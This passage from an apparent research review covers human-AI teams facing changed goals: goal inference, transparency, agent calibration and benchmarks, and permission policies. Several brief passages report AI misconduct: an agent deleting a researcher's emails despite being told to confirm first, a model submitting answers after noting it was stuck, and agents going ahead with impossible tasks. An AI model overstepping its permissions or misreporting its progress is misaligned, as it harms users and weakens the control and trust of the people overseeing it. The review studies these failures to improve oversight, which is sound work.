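The two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is that a planning agent's reasons save a person from working them out, while sensor uncertainty gives her more to weigh before each decision. Showing uncertainty can also make a display harder to use. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated another interface built on the model. Usability seemed to fall when the screen showed uncertainty, even though people performed better and relied more on the interface's key parts.

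### Agreement with and without understanding

A person may agree with a machine because she has reached the same conclusion or because she has deferred to it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022), in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, distinguished these cases. Ninety people recruited online played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Each participant made a first judgement, saw an AI adviser's verdict, then made the final decision. Some participants received no information about the landing conditions, which were the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. Others saw the conditions, and some of this group also had to answer questions about them.

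In their first judgements, people who had not seen the conditions tended to agree with the adviser 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for those who had. Once they knew the adviser's verdict, people in every group agreed with it about 90% of the time. Those who had not seen the conditions reached that level by changing their minds more often, so the groups had similar rates of final agreement despite quite different levels of understanding.

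Srivastava and colleagues made the adviser correct in every case, so deferring to it did no harm. If mission control had just ranked the probe's safety above a quick landing and the adviser had still been using the old ranking, the people who had not seen the conditions would have had little basis for noticing the mismatch. Collecting partners' judgements before they learn each other's answers is therefore a better way to find out whether they share an understanding.

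### Using an inferred goal and displaying it

People cannot always announce a new goal. Two online experiments studied machines that infer the goal instead, and the experiments' results seem at first to conflict.

In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), people worked with a virtual robot to clear a map of five or six tasks. Either partner could complete some of the tasks alone, but others needed both at once, and whoever arrived first had to wait. The person clicked on a task and an avatar travelled to it. The partners aimed to finish as quickly as possible and could not communicate.

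Everyone completed 15 rounds with each of three robots:

- a fixed robot, which kept to its opening plan unless it became unworkable;
- a reactive robot, which planned again each time the person reached a task;
- a predictive robot, which planned again while the person was still on the way.

For half the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice immediately. For the others, it used Bayesian updating to infer the choice from the avatar's movement. Liu and colleagues made the avatar follow a curved path so that the robot would sometimes infer the wrong choice, and its leading guess was wrong about 27% of the time.

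In the data from 196 people, teams finished a round 0.52 seconds sooner on average with the reactive robot than with the fixed one. Compared with the reactive robot, the robot that inferred the goal saved another 0.47 seconds, and the robot that received the choice directly saved 0.69 seconds, so imperfect inference gave about two-thirds of the benefit of perfect knowledge. A wrong guess probably did little harm because the robot kept revising it as the avatar moved. The person and the robot also competed for the same task less often with the inferring robot (8.6% of the time) than with the fixed one (18.1%).

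On seven-point scales covering qualities such as trust and fluency, people rated the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive robot, and the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one.

In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) gave every participant an agent that inferred their goal, and varied whether they could see its guesses. The participant moved a worker across a grid to an assigned station, and the agent had to fetch the matching tool and join the worker there in as few steps as possible. One group could not see the guesses, another always saw which stations the agent still considered possible, and a third could see them by pressing a button. Among the 279 people analysed, the three groups did not differ significantly in steps, time or workload.

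Amitai and colleagues conclude that the display nevertheless improved people's perception of the collaboration. The evidence is weak, since satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups either. Their conclusion is based on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. Of the people who could not see the guesses, 36% expressed confusion about the agent, while 49% of those who always saw them mentioned deliberately trying to influence it. The display may well have changed how people thought about the agent, but these percentages count different kinds of remark and do not measure how good the collaboration felt.

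| | Liu and colleagues | Amitai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Whether and when the robot used the person's goal | Whether the person could see the agent's guesses |
| Who made the comparison | The same people, with three robots | Different people in each condition |
| Effect on the task | Faster completion | No significant difference |
| Effect on ratings | Higher ratings | No significant difference |

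The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Liu and colleagues compared robots with and without inference, and none of the robots displayed information about it. In the later experiment, every group had an agent that inferred the goal, so all groups already had the kind of benefit Liu and colleagues measured, and any benefit from the display would be additional.

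There was probably little to add, because one clear step could be enough to communicate the goal, and the participant could see from the agent's next move whether it had worked. The agent multiplied a station's probability by 0.05 whenever the worker moved away from it, rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, and committed to a station when its probability passed 0.95. If only two stations were possible and they were equally likely, a single step away from one would raise the other's probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 0.952.

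Amitai's study may also have missed some effect on the ratings because each participant saw only one version of the agent, whereas Liu's participants could compare three robots.

Neither experiment changed the team's overall objective. Liu's participants chose a new task every few seconds, but they were always trying to clear the map, and the robot had the full list of tasks. Amitai's participants went to an assigned station. Displaying the inferred goal should help most when the inference is wrong, its effects are not yet visible, and the person can correct it directly, as with the cook who switches from a smoothie to a parfait.

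### A proposed map of goals

A display of current goals may not draw attention to changes in them. In *Navigating Team Cognition*, Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023) point out that Chen's model does not cover how to highlight changes or help partners negotiate over them. They propose a shared display, Goal Terrain, that would show the team's goals and subgoals, how these depend on one another, the available resources and time, and the expectations behind the plan, such as a weather forecast. Software would compare events with the plan, highlight the differences and update the estimated chance of reaching each goal. If a goal became unreachable, the display would offer alternatives and their projected outcomes.

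In one example, a human scout, two ground robots and a drone have to deal with a suspicious package on a road before a convoy arrives. The drone can search for a remote detonator or watch for enemy fighters, but it can't do both. If the team finds several packages, the system would notify the team members and suggest bringing in more resources, slowing the convoy or diverting it. These notifications could be especially useful when someone adds or reorders goals, because the team would see which other goals lose resources.

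Goal Terrain is so far only a design. Carraway and colleagues list requirements and provide a rough concept drawing, leaving building and testing a working version to future research. They hope it will help teams adapt faster, but they have no data on this.

Goal Terrain would highlight departures from the stored plan, but the drone in the valley example followed its stored plan exactly. If nobody entered the new goal, the map would show a sweep on schedule and might reassure anyone who checked it. A fair test would therefore include some goal changes that nobody enters, and measure whether teams with the map notice them later than teams without it.

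### Detecting disagreement from actions

A monitoring program could look for disagreement without waiting for anyone to enter a change. It would infer each member's goal from what that member does, and then estimate the chance that the goals differ. Suppose the program assigns a probability *p* that the searchers in the valley are pursuing the new goal, and *q* that the drone is. If it treats the two as independent, then

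P(different goals) = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

After three walks to the river bank, the switching filter described earlier gives *p* = 0.924. If the drone then starts another sweep line and *q* is 0.05, the chance that the two teammates have different goals is about 0.88, which would justify a warning to the coordinator.

The program would fail to detect an outdated goal that everyone shares, because *p* and *q* might then both be 0.05, which puts the chance of a mismatch below 0.1. Like the cooking robot, it would also be slow to distinguish goals that call for similar actions.

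### Detecting disagreement from conversation

What people say can reveal a disagreement before it affects their actions. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) sort the discrepancies between team members' pictures of the work into four types.

| Type | Meaning | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One member believes something and another believes the opposite | The operator thinks the sweep still comes first, and the coordinator thinks it does not |
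| Omission | One member lacks a belief that another holds | The coordinator knows that a boat is coming, and the operator does not |
| False belief | Established facts contradict what a member believes | The operator thinks the drone is circling the woman |
| Unsupported belief | Nothing available confirms or contradicts what a member believes | A searcher thinks he heard a second voice |

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz applied these categories to 20 pairs of people playing a video game. In each pair, a spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while a photographer had binoculars but depended on the spotter's descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels and talked over audio. A language model helped transcribe the conversations, people checked the transcripts, and another program based on a language model looked for discrepancies.

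The program found 1,447 discrepancies, from 44 to 176 per pair. Omissions were the most common type and changed least from level to level. False and unsupported beliefs were rare. If the categories are reliable, they could help pairs resolve their discrepancies, since a pair with many omissions needs to share more information, while one with many contradictions needs to discuss the information it already has.

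The average number of discrepancies in a pair's first three levels correlated at .56 with the number in its fourth. This figure measures how well earlier counts predict later ones, not how accurately the program finds discrepancies. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that the correlation may simply reflect stable differences between pairs. A talkative pair might also have a high count in every level because it gives the program more to flag.

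An attempt to validate the program compared two pairs' success at finding targets. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5. The difference is in the expected direction, but two pairs are too few to establish whether the program works.

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, gives a better idea of how accurate such methods are. It used recordings in which a director with an incomplete map guided a searcher through a building by voice. Three language models read transcripts of six conversations, 1,142 utterances in total, and recorded after each utterance what each speaker believed, wanted and had agreed to do. People did the same from the conversation alone. Annotators who could also watch video of the search produced a reference version, and a language model listed where the other records differed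 from it.

For one conversation, the researchers checked the listed differences by hand. They judged 88% correct when the model o3-mini reviewed its own record, 79% for Gemma and 73% for Claude Sonnet 4. When Claude reviewed the record that people had made without video, only 52% were correct. These percentages don't measure how many real differences the models missed. Errors by the reviewing model also inflated some totals more than others, so it is hard to say whether people or models kept better records.

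Newer models may do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the conversations themselves. People who worked without video also made many errors, since speakers do not mention everything they see and do. The models had particular trouble with spatial references and with hesitations in the transcripts. They also added more beliefs than people did that the conversation did not support. If a monitoring program did this during real work, it would interrupt the team about disagreements that did not exist.

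Both studies used all-human teams. In the valley, a program that analysed only speech would record the coordinator's announcement and everyone's acknowledgement but miss the drone's outdated goal. To detect that, it would also need the drone's flight path or stored goal. To identify harmful omissions, it would need a description of what each person's role requires. Otherwise it might flag the medic for not knowing the drone's battery level.

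### When to say more

Extra information can take up attention, interrupt people and make them too confident. Fuller displays raised workload in Helldin's experiment, but not in the experiments with the robotic mule or the tool-fetching agent. In the Mars task, some participants had to mark each chart of the proposed landing as good, bad or uncertain. They tended to find the work more demanding and frustrating, and the extra step did not significantly improve their decisions.

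Interruptions may bother people even when performance does not suffer. Amitai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt interrupted when a robot asked about their intentions, although the researchers measured no interference with the task. This makes it harder to recommend that a machine ask about every possible change.

A check is worth the interruption if the partner's goal is likely enough to be out of date. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to confirm the drone's goal, and an unnoticed outdated goal wastes 240 seconds of flight. Confirming saves time on average if the chance of an outdated goal is above 10/240, or about 4%. During an uneventful sweep, the chance may be much lower, and a check every minute would waste more time than it saved. Just after the coordinator changes the objective, the chance is likely to be much higher. The threshold falls as the potential harm grows,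 so if the woman could die because the drone lost sight of her, even a very small chance of an outdated goal would justify the check.

False confidence is harder to include in such a calculation, because information that creates it can also make the work easier. The 2018 review reports that RoboLeader, an agent that helped people manage teams of robots, reduced people's workload and improved their performance. But when RoboLeader was highly autonomous, people tended to rely on it too much. The drone's status display could encourage the same overreliance if it showed the new goal before the flight controller had adopted it. After the goal changes, it would be safer to show the operator the controller's next waypoints, which reveal where the drone is actually going.

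## Experiments on knowing a partner's limits

A display of the drone's next waypoints shows the operator where it is going, but not whether its camera can keep a woman in view over moving water or whether it may leave her without asking. To know these things, he has to know the drone's competence boundary and its authority boundary. The drone's software also needs some estimate of its own competence and the operator's, so that it hands him the right decisions. Researchers have mostly studied these kinds of knowledge separately, in tasks with a fixed goal.

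### Learning when a machine is wrong

Knowing when a machine fails is more useful than knowing how often. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how people learn this. They hired online workers to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin, which recommended a label for each object. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16.

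The game generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not become good at spotting defects themselves. They could only make money by working out when Marvin was wrong. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8.

In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about every object with a certain pair of features, such as small circles, and right about everything else. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before she realised that colour didn't matter.

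Bansal and colleagues varied how simple this boundary was. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected workers' choices. In three versions, Marvin never failed outside the pattern, and failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted it. Workers in these versions chose the better option more often as they played. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, and the share of workers choosing the better option stayed close to half.

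The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the pattern, accepting earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent in this version, compared with 4 cents in the others. A worker who always pressed "compute" lost little, so some may have been cautious rather than confused. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. This probably also excluded some who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

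Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can produce different team results, and that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate system if its errors are easier to predict. For the searchers in the valley, a camera that always misses people under wet trees might be better than one that misses slightly fewer people but in unpredictable places.

### When an update moves the boundary

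An update can make a machine more accurate and the team worse, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They call an update compatible to the extent that it preserves the successes people have learned to rely on:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

For example, an old model might be right on 80 of 100 cases. Its user has learned which 80, so she accepts its answers on those and decides the other 20 alone. She gets 14 of the 20 right, and the team scores 94. The new model is right on 90 cases, including all 20 that she decides alone, but it is wrong on 10 of the 80 she trusts. Its compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. She still accepts its answers on the same 80 cases, including the 10 it gets wrong, so the team's score falls to 84.

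Once she has relearned the boundary, she can accept the new model's answer on 90 of every 100 cases and decide the other 10 alone. If she gets 70% of those 10 right, as before, the team gets 97 right. Compared with before the update, the team therefore gets 10 fewer cases right in every 100 while she relearns, and 3 more in every 100 afterwards. If relearning takes her 100 cases, the team needs more than 300 further cases to make up the loss.

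A smaller improvement might serve her better. A model that kept all 80 of the old successes and added 5 more would be only 85% accurate, but the team's accuracy would stay at 94% and she would not have to relearn anything. Bansal and colleagues propose training such models with a penalty for errors the old model did not make. Developers can adjust the penalty's size to trade accuracy against compatibility. Without the penalty, the training methods then in use did not produce compatible updates on data from three high-stakes fields.

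Developers could also tell users what has changed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes "behavior descriptions", accounts of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. If the user knew which 10 cases the new model got wrong, she would not have to discover them by trusting its wrong answers.

### A failure without a warning

Workers in the assembly-line game learned of each mistake immediately, but people supervising a vehicle may learn of one only when it causes damage. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 people in a flight simulator to identify armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels. An automated pilot flew the aircraft, which took damage whenever it came within range of an armed ship. One version of the pilot followed a set search pattern and left the person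 to steer around armed ships, while the other steered around them itself.

The second version reduced damage, especially when there were many ships. But in a few busy scenarios its software could not find a safe path, and it flew on towards an armed ship without warning anyone. Some participants did not take over when this happened.

Agbeyibor and colleagues call this overreliance. Eye trackers showed that people looked at the control station as much with the second version as with the first, so they had not simply stopped watching the screen, though averages don't show where anyone was looking when the software failed. In the busy scenarios, participants also did worse on a question about the situation with the second version (44.4% passed, against 70.3% with the first). These figures are not really comparable, however, because participants had to name the emptiest part of the search area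 with one version and count ships with the other.

After a failure, participants trusted the automated pilot less. Many said they would let a real one handle general navigation but not precise flying near enemy ships. That describes its limits fairly well, but some participants had to fly into danger to learn those limits. The software could have warned them, since it had already failed to find a safe path.

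### Confidence and handing over

To give a useful warning, a machine has to estimate its own chance of success. Its estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance.

Calibration differs from *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. An agent that completes 30 of 100 tasks and gives every task a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone choose which tasks to assign it. If it instead gave 95% to the tasks it will complete and 85% to those it will fail, it would discriminate perfectly but be badly overconfident. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

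Learning to defer uses such estimates to divide decisions between a machine and a person. If the machine's chance of being right on a case is *m* and the person's is *h*, the machine should hand the case over when

*h* − *c* > *m*

where *c* is the cost of the interruption, on the same scale. The machine learns both estimates, or a rule that combines them, from past cases for which it has its own answer, the person's answer and the correct one. A machine that is only 60% likely to be right should still keep a case if the person would do worse.

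Suppose the drone's software is 60% likely to judge correctly whether the woman is moving, the operator is 80% likely, and interrupting him carries a penalty of 0.1. The software should ask him, since 0.8 minus the penalty is 0.7, which is more than 0.6. If it wrongly estimates its own chance at 90%, it will decide alone.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies a similar rule to language-model agents that work over many steps. The agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and it hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is high enough. A mathematical analysis and simulations indicate that the method depends on good calibration. The paper leaves open whether current language models are calibrated well enough.

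### Do agents predict their own failures?

Tests in 2025 and early 2026 found that agents were badly overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except within the Claude family.

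In a second experiment, each model received nine programming contracts in a row, about half of which it could solve, and chose whether to accept each one. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to roughly half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

Sonnet declined more contracts but did not become better at telling those it could fulfil from those it couldn't. Declining more let it benefit from the ability it already had, since a model that accepts everything gains nothing from knowing which contracts are riskier. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, so the main problem was the estimates rather than how the models used them.

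In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent attempt 100 longer programming tasks. Separate agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success at several points.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate a quarter of the way through | Three-quarters of the way through | After the work was finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
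| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The confidence estimates fell during the work and were higher again for the finished code. The drop was of little use as a warning because it was similar on tasks the agent solved and tasks it failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewing agent becomes more confident because the finished code looks plausible.

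Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by almost the same amount for working code (0.11) as for faulty code (0.12), so its calibration improved but it got no better at telling the two apart. The other two models' estimates fell more for faulty code, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

Asking several models was not a good check either. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction of success or failure before any work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

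Barkan's team had found that the Claude Sonnet models it tested became more confident as they worked through long tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident in Kaddour's experiment. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Barkan's team questioned the agent doing the work rather than a separate one. An operator should therefore not assume that an agent's chances of success rise or fall with its confidence.

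An agent's estimate of whether it will fail is most useful at the start, before anyone has spent time on the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small open models on simulated household tasks. Over all steps, the smaller model's estimates scored 0.784 for discrimination on a small set of tasks. At the first step, before special training, the two models' estimates scored only 0.56 and 0.60 on a larger set. With randomness removed from its output, the smaller model gave an estimate of exactly 50% at the first step of every task. An agent that has been trying for a long time is probably failing, so a high score over all steps can hide an inability to predict failure at the start.

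### Impossible tasks and missing information

An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks the means to do a task. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several agents had solved and removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. This gave 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. The researchers checked 283 of them and confirmed that over 94% were impossible.

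Cheng and colleagues told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. The models wrongly went ahead with between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (a small Qwen model) of the impossible tasks. A model's ability did not reliably predict how often it made this mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the most original tasks, 59.6%, but went ahead with 54.6% of the impossible ones. GPT-5.5's lower rate may partly reflect general caution, since it solved only 51.1% of the original tasks, and an agent that refused everything would never wrongly go ahead. They report that dividing the work between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%.

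Other tasks are possible if the agent asks for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) added three to five gaps to each of 300 software engineering and database query tasks. The gaps were missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. For example, a query might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human questions, and they had to fill every gap to pass.

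Asking about everything would also be unhelpful, so the researchers measured both the share of gaps that an agent's questions resolved and the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 80% and 8%. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low, is 14.5%.

The results for database queries were as follows. A pass means success in at least one of three attempts.

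| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model in the paper's results table passed more than 10% of the software engineering tasks when it had to ask for missing information. The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but did not always act on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

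The pass rates understate how good the models were at asking. If a task has four gaps and an agent has an independent 60% chance of resolving each one, it will resolve all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, though it is also low for most of the models.

Agents also have to start a task before they can work out what to ask. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. A coordinator who asks "any questions?" just after changing the objective may therefore hear none, so the drone's software would need another chance to ask once it had started the new task.

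Training can improve this skill. After Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks, including in the field it had not trained on. Newer versions of the four large models have since come out, so the scores are already dated.

### What the machine knows about the person

The rule for handing over cases needs an estimate of the person's ability as well as the machine's. The HiL-Bench tests did not require an estimate of the person's ability because the simulated human could fill every gap the researchers had created. Real users may not know the answer, or may need to check with someone else first. An agent could do well on such a test and still ask the drone's operator questions meant for the medic.

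People's abilities also change with their workload. In Agbeyibor's simulator, the automated pilot that left people to steer around armed ships suffered negligible damage when there were few ships, but more when there were many fast ones. A machine that learned to hand over difficult flying in quiet conditions would do so at a bad moment in busy ones. The software therefore needs an estimate of *h* that is specific to the operator, the kind of decision and the current workload.

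Training methods can include a simple model of what the user knows. For example, the penalty for incompatible updates is based on the assumption that the user has learned where the old model was right. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tested eight ways of tailoring that penalty to individual users. On average, their effects on the balance between accuracy and compatibility ranged from about 6% worse to 10% better.

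Language models can form a richer picture of their users from conversation, but that picture may be wrong. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz had models track what two speakers believed, the models added beliefs that the conversation did not support. An agent that wrongly infers that the operator knows the goal has changed will have no reason to mention it.

### Who may decide

A machine may be able to do something well and still need permission. People can set an agent's permissions one action at a time, write rules in advance, or let another program decide. Yan (2026) compared these approaches in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

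One group approved or blocked each action. A model automatically reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. They had fewer prompts to answer, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

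Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the time, and only 15 went ahead because of an "allow" rule. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible because spending, sending and deleting each included some actions that the task required and some that went beyond it. "Never" would have blocked the required actions, and "allow" would have permitted the others. Whether an email was acceptable depended on the user's goal, which no general rule about emails could capture.

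Practitioners describe a similar problem. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed 115. Participants said their permission decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running. They may behave differently when a prompt actually interrupts them.

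Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve out of fatigue. A refusal can be ambiguous too. If the operator refuses to let the drone leave the woman, he may mean "not yet" or "not while she is alone", and the software needs to establish which he meant before it requests permission again.

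Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than only at the end. Confirming during the task gives a person a chance to stop an agent that has misunderstood the goal.

Software could show fewer permission prompts by predicting a user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used a survey of 205 people to design a preliminary model that does this for data access. Existing products give users less choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. An agent may also ignore a limit that exists only as an instruction. For example, one began deleting a researcher's emails even though she had told it to confirm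 first.

### When a new objective moves both boundaries

A machine's competence boundary can move without any change in the machine, because "reliable" means reliable enough for the current purpose. In the assembly-line game, if a correct acceptance gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, accepting pays only when the chance that Marvin is right is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 4 cents and a loss of 16, that threshold is 80%, so a worker should accept Marvin's advice on objects it labels correctly 85% of the time. If the factory starts making aircraft parts and a wrong acceptance loses 36 cents, the threshold rises to 90%. Marvin is as accurate as before, but a worker who has learned to accept its advice on those objects and keeps doing so now loses an average of 2 cents on each one.

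A new objective can also change which answer is correct. During the sweep, the drone was right to fly on after finishing a line, but after the find it should stay. Past decisions then become poor training data for learning to defer, because they show who was right about the old task.

The same change also alters what the drone may do on its own. Nobody minded if it left a patch of empty grass without asking, but leaving the woman should require the coordinator's approval.

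| | During the sweep | After the find |
|---|---|---|
| What the drone must do well | Spot a warm body on open ground | Keep one person in view over moving water |
| What the operator has seen of this | Many successful lines | Nothing |
| May it fly on without asking? | Yes | No |

The operator's experience leads him to overestimate both the drone's competence and its authority. He has watched it make dozens of decisions to move on, all of them correct and made without his help. That experience gives him little reason to check the decision, even though it is now the one he most needs to check. A mistake about the drone's competence can lead to a mistake about its authority, since people who are familiar with an agent and trust it tend to watch it less closely.

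The operator probably can't relearn the boundaries by trial and error. Marvin's workers needed dozens of rounds with immediate feedback to learn a simple pattern, but the operator may not find out that the drone has lost the woman until she has drifted out of sight.

Researchers could measure how much trust formed under the old payoffs misleads people by changing the payoffs halfway through the assembly-line game. They would tell some workers only that the goal had changed, and others which of Marvin's recommendations were no longer safe to accept. If the second group adjusted much faster, that would show that announcing a new goal is not enough.

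In the valley, the drone's permissions could lapse when the coordinator changes the objective, until she grants them again. Renewing them all at once would bring a burst of prompts at a busy moment, and Yan's participants approved many actions that they should have blocked. It would be better for the software to ask first about the permissions that the new goal affects, starting with whether the drone may leave the woman.

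## Tests of language-model agents when the user's goal changes

Asking for fresh permission after the objective changes only helps if the software has registered the new objective. A user can give a language-model agent a new objective by typing a sentence. In 2026 several groups published benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) that test whether the old objective still affects what the agent does. Agents usually did much worse when they had to work out the final goal from a changing conversation than when they received it in one message. The length of the conversation explains only a small part of this drop, and neither summaries nor lists of current requirements have eliminated it.

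### Building a test with a changing goal

Researchers need to know the right answer to score an agent automatically. Writing new tasks with known answers for every possible change of mind would be slow, so they use an existing task as the user's final goal and add a different request before it. Suppose a benchmark has a database task that asks for a shop's sales in Brooklyn in 2025, along with the correct figure. A language model writes an opening request for sales in 2024 and a later message saying "Sorry, I meant 2025". The original grader can then score the agent's last answer.

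Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux in this way. It represents the user's goal as a set of requirements, which three operations can change:

- *Add* puts a new requirement into the set.
- *Delete* takes one out.
- *Replace* swaps one for another.

In the sales example, the set might start as {Brooklyn, 2024}. The user adds "online orders only", then withdraws it and replaces 2024 with 2025, which leaves {Brooklyn, 2025}. The conversation now contains two stale items, the replaced year and the withdrawn condition. Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn condition in the test only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. If the shop sold everything online, an agent that still obeyed "online orders only" would get the right figure, and the test would miss the error.

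These operations cover goals that users add, revise or withdraw, but not goals that they reorder.

### Interrupting an agent at work

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents partway through a task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on five simulated websites, including a map, a shop and a discussion forum. A language model rewrote each task as an opening request and one or more updates, and the researchers reviewed the rewritten tasks. An update can supply a missing detail (an *addition*), correct a wrong one (a *revision*) or remove an unnecessary one (a *retraction*).

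The agent first completed the opening request, which showed how many actions it took. The researchers then replayed that run, inserted the update 60% of the way through by default, and let the agent continue. For comparison, they scored runs in which the agent never received the update against the same final goal. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded, calculated from the paper's counts, with the no-update result in brackets.

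| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six models used the updates, since they succeeded more often with them than without. Most successes came quickly. After an addition, Opus completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty.

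The retraction results are harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues required every update to be necessary for the right answer, yet Opus succeeded on 30% of the retraction tasks without being told that the user had withdrawn a condition. This suggests that many of the withdrawn conditions made no difference to the answer, a problem the IntentFlux rule is meant to prevent.

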